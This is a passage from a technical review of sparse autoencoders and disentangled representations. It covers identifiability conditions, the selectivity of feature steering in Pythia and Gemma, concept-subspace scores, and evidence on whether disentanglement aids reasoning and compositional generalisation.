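| Top-K | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the complete method was almost perfectly consistent. Part of the gain was to be expected, because half of the true activations were negative and an ordinary Top-K SAE cannot represent them directly. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least consistent codes. Because the encoder is expressive enough to do better, Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

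### When the answer is unique

Squires and Ravikumar give a general way to test whether a method's assumptions determine the concepts. Suppose someone replaces the true concepts with altered ones, such as mixtures of them, and adjusts the map from concepts to activations so that the activations stay the same. No one can detect the replacement from the data if the assumptions allow both the distribution of the altered concepts and the adjusted map. The answer is unique for practical purposes if the only changes the assumptions allow are reordering and rescaling the concepts.

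Applied to dictionaries, this gives a unique answer under four conditions:

1. Each activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of the active concepts' directions.
2. At most s concepts are active at once.
3. Every combination of s concepts can occur, with strengths that vary freely.
4. The spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of linearly dependent entries, is greater than 2s.

The fourth condition also appeared in the discussion of superposition, where the dictionary was known. Together, the four conditions determine both the dictionary and the code. The four entries in the plane fail the fourth condition because any three of them are linearly dependent. Their spark is therefore 3, but two active concepts require a spark of at least 5.

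Training an ordinary SAE does not ensure a high spark, so the SAE has no such guarantee, although a user can check the finished dictionary. The guarantee is likely to fail when a concept needs several dimensions. If an SAE represents the circle of weekdays with three or more entries in one plane, the spark is at most 3, and the guarantee no longer covers inputs with more than one active feature, even if none of those features relate to weekdays.

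Real SAEs also violate the first condition because they don't reconstruct activations exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version for SAEs with small errors. It requires entries that are active together to be nearly perpendicular, and concepts to occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

### Steering one feature

Even a feature that recurs in every SAE may be a poor control if it affects several concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 382,459 generated training sentences and another 1,007 for testing. Each had labels for four concepts:

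- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. Mueller and colleagues could make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often by repeating some sentences more than others.

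Several types of SAE, including ReLU and Top-K SAEs, were trained on the activations that the sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes trained with the concept labels served as a comparison. The probes identified the concepts much better than the SAEs unless the correlation between science and positive sentiment was about 0.9 or higher. Labels are therefore the better choice for someone who knows in advance which concept to look for.

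The SAEs still combined high disentanglement with low completeness. Even for a yes-or-no value, such as whether a sentence is positive, prediction accuracy generally didn't level off until about ten features were used, and for ReLU SAEs it was still rising at 10 to 50. The SAEs therefore encoded concepts in groups of features, although they weren't trained to form groups.

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered one feature at a time:

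1. They chose the feature whose activation correlated best with a concept value.
2. They set it to five times its highest activation in the training data and decoded the result.
3. They added back the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that this error would not count as an effect of steering.
4. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

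Steering did move the intended concept. After the opening "Once upon a time", Gemma-2-2B originally continued with an anecdote about a box of pencils. With the science feature raised, it wrote about a girl with a genetic disorder. But other concepts usually moved too. The selectivity of a feature is

|effect on its own value| / total of |effects on the values of the other concepts|

This is a ratio of effects, so it can exceed 1. The table gives the average, with the best feature's value in brackets. The shift-trained SAEs learn from differences between pairs of sentences.

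| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift-trained | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift-trained | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect, but this total covers many values. For a sentiment feature, the other three concepts have eight values between them, so the average side effect is 43% of the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average is 15%. Top-K features are thus much better controls than ReLU features on Pythia-70M, but they still have side effects.

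Disentanglement and selectivity probably differ partly because they depend on different vectors. A disentanglement score reflects when a feature is active, which depends on its encoder vector. Steering a feature adds more of its decoder vector to the network's activations, and that vector may affect several concepts in later layers.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of steering each feature alone. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the comparison, so the features hardly interacted.

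Additivity concerns how effects combine, while selectivity concerns which concepts they reach. Suppose two features have these effects on the log-odds:

| Steered feature | Positive sentiment | Science |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +3 |
| A and B together | +3 | +5 |

The effects add up exactly, so R² is 1. But feature A, which is supposed to control sentiment, changes science just as much. Code 3, the rotated code for the disc, behaves the same way. The effects of changing several of its units add up, but raising the first unit by 0.3 moves the disc by 0.2 and also changes the hue coordinates.

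Predictable side effects are easier to correct than interactions. If the effects in the table also grow in proportion to steering strength, combining 0.75 times A with -0.5 times B would raise sentiment by 1 and leave science unchanged, even though neither feature is selective. Mueller and colleagues did not test such corrections, and the R² values do not show that each effect is proportional to steering strength.

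### Replies in defence of SAEs

Dana Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. They found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues had chosen features by correlation, which finds the ones that detect a concept.

They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly each feature affects the final probe. The effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the method selects features for a large effect on the target without penalising side effects. A selection rule that also penalised side effects might find better controls.

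Another reply is that ordinary SAEs are trained on the wrong data. In 2025, Joshi and colleagues proposed sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the difference between the activations for two inputs. If the inputs differ only in tense and sentiment, the difference should contain only those concepts, and a proof shows that such differences can identify them. In Mueller and colleagues' test, sparse shift autoencoders kept identifying science and positive sentiment about equally well even when the two always occurred together in training.

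The shift autoencoders' best features were also among the most selective, but their average selectivity was no better than that of Top-K SAEs. The test may not have suited them because Mueller and colleagues paired sentences at random. Two random sentences from the uncorrelated data differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so the changes were not very sparse. They also trained the shift autoencoders on the last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer, which makes the comparison less direct.

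The data were also narrow, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They covered only four categorical concepts, in generated sentences that are very different from the text researchers normally train SAEs on. Exact labels make the side effects easy to measure, but the results cannot show how common these effects are in ordinary use.

The ReLU SAEs were also much less sparse than the Top-K SAEs. On Pythia-70M at a correlation of 0.1, about 45% of the ReLU features were active on a typical input, compared with about 2% of the Top-K features. An SAE with almost half of its features active has hardly separated anything, so its low selectivity is weak evidence about sparser ReLU SAEs. The Top-K results are better evidence against using SAEs for control, although on Gemma-2-2B these SAEs reconstructed only about 78% of the variance.

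All the steering tests changed one or two features, even though a concept typically took about ten, so the tests don't show whether steering the whole group would be more selective.

### Whether a subspace contains all of a concept

Controlling a concept through a group requires knowing which directions belong to it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use labels to find a subspace for a concept and then train linear classifiers to evaluate it. Two of their scores measure containment, and the other two measure disentanglement from a second concept:

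- **Retention** is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside the subspace. It should be high.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of predicting the concept from what remains after deleting the subspace. It should be low.
- **Purity** is the error rate in predicting the second concept from inside the subspace. It should be high.
- **Interference** is the error rate in predicting the second concept after deleting the subspace. It should be low.

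Their first example uses short biographies labeled with two genders and 28 professions. BERT, an older language model, turns the biographies into vectors. They compared two ways of finding a subspace. One takes the weight vectors of an ordinary linear classifier. The other uses LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, to find the directions in which the activations vary together with the labels. All figures are percentages.

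| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, classifier | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, reference for best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, classifier | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, reference for best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

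Both methods find a subspace from which gender can be predicted almost perfectly. But even after the classifier's subspace is deleted, a new classifier still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy, because BERT encodes the information redundantly. A direction that predicts gender is therefore not necessarily the only one. Like the SAEs, these supervised methods can find different directions in the same network.

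How well two concepts separate also depends on which one is deleted. Deleting LEACE's gender subspace raises the error in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while deleting its profession subspace raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Part of the difference arises because gender takes up one dimension and profession takes up many. Some overlap may also be unavoidable. Naowarat and colleagues point out that no subspace can separate concepts that are fundamentally entangled.

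Making a group larger can improve containment but reduce purity. Naowarat and colleagues searched HuBERT, a speech model, for a subspace that identifies speakers but not phones (individual speech sounds). They used LEACE with recordings of 1,172 speakers and tested the subspace on new speakers.

| Dimensions in speaker subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
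| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |

With 40 dimensions, the subspace contains little information about phones but misses much of what the layer encodes about speakers. With 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, it contains nearly all the speaker information, but a classifier can also identify phones from it about 70% of the time. Altering that whole subspace to change a voice would therefore risk changing the words too.

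## Whether disentangled representations help with later tasks

A code can serve a task well without giving each factor its own unit or group of units. It has to contain the information the task needs, in a form the next stage can use. Sceptics argue that this is enough, and this can be proved for one common kind of classifier.

Suppose a linear classifier computes w · z from a code z, and training penalises the squared length of the weights w. If we rotate every code by a rotation R, the weights Rw give the same outputs as before, because (Rw) · (Rz) = w · z, and have the same length as w. Training on the same examples, however few, therefore produces an equivalent classifier. Such a classifier learns to recognise red discs as fast from code 3 as from code 2, although every unit of code 3 mixes hue and position.

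The right factors also depend on the task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food but useful to one looking for a place to climb out. Large models also do well without being trained to separate factors. Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* that networks trained like BYOL perform very well on later tasks although their codes are not fully disentangled.

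Bengio and colleagues hoped that separating factors would let a network learn from fewer examples, transfer what it has learned to new tasks, and cope with changes in irrelevant factors. The argument about rotation doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover codes that mix factors nonlinearly, like code 4, or learners that examine one unit at a time, like decision trees.

### Accuracy from 100 examples

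In their 12,000-model study, Locatello and colleagues tested the simplest later task, which is to predict the factors from the finished code. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. For each code, they calculated

efficiency = accuracy with 100 examples / accuracy with 10,000 examples

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency, even for trees, which should benefit most from factors that lie along single units.

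A higher ratio doesn't always mean a better code, though. A code with accuracies of 60% and 90% has an efficiency of 0.67, while a code with accuracies of 30% and 33% has an efficiency of 0.91 despite being worse at both training-set sizes. Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the variants of dSprites and to some degree on Shapes3D, but the relationship was weak or absent on other data sets. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether the better codes were more accurate because they were better separated or because they contained more information. They also caution that their models did not disentangle reliably, so better-separated codes might give different results.

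### Puzzles with a missing picture

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task, modelled on a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Between one and three factors, such as the colour of the floor, stay constant along each row. The model has to choose the picture that fits from six candidates.

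"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" describes an experiment with 360 VAE-type encoders trained on pictures from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites. Ten reasoning networks were trained on each encoder's codes, 3,600 in total. During the first 20,000 training steps, the networks' accuracy correlated strongly with the encoders' β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, slightly less with DCI disentanglement, and fairly weakly with MIG and SAP. Since MIG and SAP mainly measure compactness and the other three mainly measure modularity, the result gives no special support to encoding a concept in a single unit rather than a block of units.

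By 100,000 steps, accuracy no longer correlated strongly with disentanglement, and reconstruction error predicted it better. The benefit was therefore faster learning rather than a better final result. The "few examples" were also few only by comparison, since each step used 32 new puzzles and 20,000 steps used 640,000.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with weakly supervised encoders. Encoders with a lower training loss led to better reasoning, but again only when the reasoning network had trained on few puzzles. This links faster learning to how well the encoder was trained, which is not quite the same as how well it separated the factors.

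### Separation or readability

Nai and colleagues tested whether something other than separation explained the faster learning. They trained 360 VAE-type encoders and 360 BYOL encoders. They then trained five reasoning networks of the earlier type and five transformers for 10,000 steps on each encoder's codes.

The best BYOL codes did at least as well as the best VAE codes, despite being much less disentangled. On Shapes3D, with the earlier type of reasoning network, the BYOL codes reached 87.1% and the VAE codes 84.8%, a gap smaller than the variation between BYOL's own runs. On the modified dSprites, with transformers, the BYOL codes reached 78.1% and the VAE codes 66.4%. On one measure of disentanglement, the BYOL codes scored 0.13 on both datasets, while the VAE codes scored 0.60 on Shapes3D and 0.29 on the modified dSprites.

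Nai and colleagues then compared disentanglement with informativeness, which they define as the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the factors from the code. They also calculated an adjusted version of each disentanglement score by subtracting the average score of the five encoders with the most similar informativeness. The table shows rank correlations with reasoning accuracy for the VAE encoders on Shapes3D, using the earlier type of reasoning network.

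| Property of the code | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| FactorVAE score, adjusted | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| DCI disentanglement, adjusted | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| MIG, adjusted | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

At 1,000 steps, the FactorVAE score predicted accuracy as well as informativeness did. After that, informativeness was clearly the better predictor, and the adjustment removed most of the correlation between disentanglement and accuracy. For BYOL encoders, most disentanglement scores correlated negatively with accuracy.

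This is good evidence that the puzzles do not require one unit per factor, but weaker evidence about separation in general. A linear classifier does well only if the code contains the information in a linearly readable form, so informativeness depends on both whether the information is present and how readable it is. If separating the factors makes them readable, then comparing codes of equal readability leaves out part of the benefit of separation.

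The same problem affects research on fairness. In a separate 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues reported that disentangled codes were associated with fairer predictions. This may be because a classifier can more easily ignore a sensitive factor that has its own unit. When Nai and colleagues ran the fairness task, informativeness again correlated most strongly with the outcome.

### Combinations missing from training

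Separate factors should also help a network handle combinations that it has never seen. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing parts of dSprites and Shapes3D from training. On dSprites, they used three levels of difficulty:

- **One combination of all factors is missing.** With each factor divided into three ranges, there are 243 combinations. Training left out one of them, a set of ellipses in the bottom right corner with particular sizes and rotations.
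- **A whole range is missing.** Training included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right.
- **Some values of a factor never occur.** Training included nothing on the right.

VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs all reconstructed the missing pictures at the first level, and all failed at the other two. How well a model separated the factors made no difference to whether it succeeded, but it did affect how it failed. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training.

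The most informative control removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a better likelihood than the full models but still drew the wrong shape for squares on the right. Perfectly separated inputs were therefore not enough for the decoder to draw these squares correctly.

Montero and colleagues also tried a task that requires recombination, in which the model has to change one property of a picture to match a second picture. The model learned highly disentangled codes without extra pressure to do so. Its average error (negative log-likelihood) was 13.7 when a single combination of properties was missing from the training data, 346 when a range of combinations was missing, and 19,139 when the values themselves were new. Training errors were all between 31 and 51.

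In the first β-VAE experiments, a classifier could tell which factor had changed even for small squares, which the model had never seen. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the test measured only whether a classifier could read the code, not whether the decoder could draw the picture. However, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that when models fail, their encoders also map unseen combinations to the wrong place in the latent space.

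Models with a separate slot for each object do somewhat better. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), they solved the case of a missing range but still had trouble with shape and new rotations. Montero and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues in which networks invented simple languages. Entangled and disentangled codes both handled new combinations if the training set was rich enough, although the compositional languages were easier to learn.

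### How a decoder loses the separation

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* examines why networks fail on new combinations of values even when their inputs are perfectly disentangled. The networks learn to draw a bright spot at a given position (x, y). Training includes every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region at the centre of the picture.

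Some networks received each coordinate as a single number, and others received it as a vector of units with a bump of activity at the right place. Both kinds of input represented x and y in separate units. Neither kind of network could draw spots correctly throughout the missing region. They drew several spots at once, combining training pictures that had the right x or the right y. Inside the networks, x and y became less separate from layer to layer.

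Two changes solved the problem:

1. The first gave every value of x and y its own picture-sized grid of weights, with a penalty that favours simple patterns. The grids came to contain vertical and horizontal stripes, and the spot belongs where two stripes cross.
2. The second added pictures of single stripes to the training data, so that the network learned to draw each coordinate separately.

For pictures N pixels wide, the number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to N³ with spots alone and to N when stripes were included. Doubling the width therefore required about eight times as many pictures with spots alone, but only about twice as many with stripes included. Bengio and colleagues hoped for this saving, but it required both separate inputs and a designer who already knew the factors and could draw each one alone. The task is also far simpler than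 learning from real images.

### Large pretrained vision models

Instead of asking whether separation leads to generalisation, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a code must look like if generalisation succeeds. Their theorem covers k concepts with two values each, a fixed encoder, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. It requires that

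- classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all 2ᵏ combinations;
- their predicted probabilities do not depend on which permitted set they were trained on.

A permitted set can be small. With k concepts, one version contains a single combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. For three concepts, that is four of the eight possible combinations.

Under these conditions, every code must be a sum of vectors, one for each concept's value, and changing different concepts must move the code in perpendicular directions. In the same setting, codes of this kind are also sufficient for generalisation.

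A small example shows why the angles matter. Suppose an encoder gives these codes:

- red square: (0, 0)
- blue square: (1, 0)
- red disc: (−0.8, 1)
- blue disc: (0.2, 1)

Suppose a code places a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (1, 0), a red disc at (−0.8, 1) and a blue disc at (0.2, 1). Changing the colour from red to blue always adds (1, 0), and changing the shape from square to disc always adds (−0.8, 1), so the code is a sum of parts, but the two directions are not perpendicular. A colour classifier trained by gradient descent on the two squares and the red disc approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the squares, where the first coordinate is 0.5. The blue disc has a first coordinate of 0.2, so the classifier labels it red. If the red disc were at (0, 1), the directions would be perpendicular, the blue disc would be at (1, 1), and the classifier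 would label it correctly.

A linear classifier exists that is correct on all four codes, but training on three of them doesn't find it. A linearly readable code can therefore still generalise badly, which qualifies the sceptics' argument. This doesn't favour single units, though, because rotation preserves angles, so code 3, with its perpendicular subspaces, is as good as code 2 by this standard.

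Uselis and colleagues then measured these properties in pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations of concept values in three data sets, including dSprites and MPI3D, and tested them on another 10%. Sums of one vector per concept value explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variance were more accurate on unseen combinations. Directions for different concepts were closer to perpendicular than in an untrained network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 compared with 0.32.

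So large models seem to develop partial separation without an objective that rewards it. The correlation does not show that separation improves accuracy, since better training could improve both. The two measurements are also not fully independent, because the "relevant part" of a code is the part that the classifiers use.

*FlowComposer* (2026) comes closer to an intervention. Its task is to recognise new pairs of attributes and objects, such as a wet cat, after training on other pairs. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects lowered the overall scores on all three data sets. But even with the component, a classifier could predict the attribute from the object's part of the code, and the object from the attribute's part, far better than chance. On some data sets, the component also seemed to remove useful information. Imperfect separation can therefore help, although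 the scores may also have fallen because removing the component made the model smaller or less flexible.

Researchers have not settled whether disentangled representations help with later tasks. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as open to debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear.

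### Finding the cause of a gain

A disentangled representation can outperform another for at least three reasons: its factors are separate, it contains more information, or its format happens to suit the learner. The experiments differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Design | Example | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare many encoders by their scores | van Steenkiste and colleagues | the task and the learner | information and readability may explain a gain |
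| Compare encoders with similar readability | Nai and colleagues | linear readability, approximately | separation may be what improves readability |
| Supply the true factors | Montero and colleagues | complete information and separation | a mixed code might do equally well |
| Remove the separating component | *FlowComposer* | the data and the rest of the model | the component may help in other ways |
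| Rotate a code | Liu and Cao | information and linear readability | the result may depend on the learner |

Rotation is the cleanest test of whether factors need their own units. *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization* (Liu and Cao, 2025) uses it with a method that picks the object matching a description. For each word, the method predicts the value of every unit separately and how certain each prediction is. "Red" gives confident predictions for the colour units and uncertain ones for the shape unit. The method then combines the words' predictions, weighted by certainty, and chooses the object whose code is nearest to the result.

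On two sets of disentangled codes from simulated environments, Liu and Cao's method was correct for 100% of the unseen combinations. A small CLIP-style model given the same codes reached only 68.8% and 57.9%, so the choice of learner made a large difference. Liu and Cao also rotated the codes of a toy data set by up to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell towards 45 degrees, where the mixing is greatest, and recovered by 90 degrees, where a rotation only swaps axes and reverses a sign. But their method assumes that each word relates to particular units, so the drop doesn't show that the task itself requires disentangled codes.

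### Equal information in three codes

Choosing between the three views would require an experiment that gives the same learners the same information in three forms: one unit per factor, one block per factor, and shared units. Each of these studies compares at most two of the forms or changes something else at the same time.

In the experiment with bright spots, both single units and blocks failed in the missing region. Yang and colleagues found that blocks generalised better, but their blocks also had more capacity. Whether single units help more than rotated codes depends on the learner. A linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights cannot distinguish them, but Liu and Cao's method can.

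Superposition is the hardest case to match because it stores more concepts than there are units. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need at least k dimensions to read k concepts correctly in every combination. The triangle code stores three concepts in two neurons, so it does not meet this requirement, although it loses nothing if at most one concept is active at a time. A comparison that uses every combination of factors, as dSprites does, would therefore put shared codes at a disadvantage they might not have on text, where most concepts are absent most of the time.

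A fair test would vary how many concepts occur together and confirm at each level that all three codes still determine the concepts. It would also use at least two learners, one whose performance doesn't change when the code is rotated and one that reads units individually. If single units did better only with the second learner, the gain would come from the match between code and learner. If separate codes also did better with the first learner, on combinations missing from training, that would be evidence that separation itself helps.
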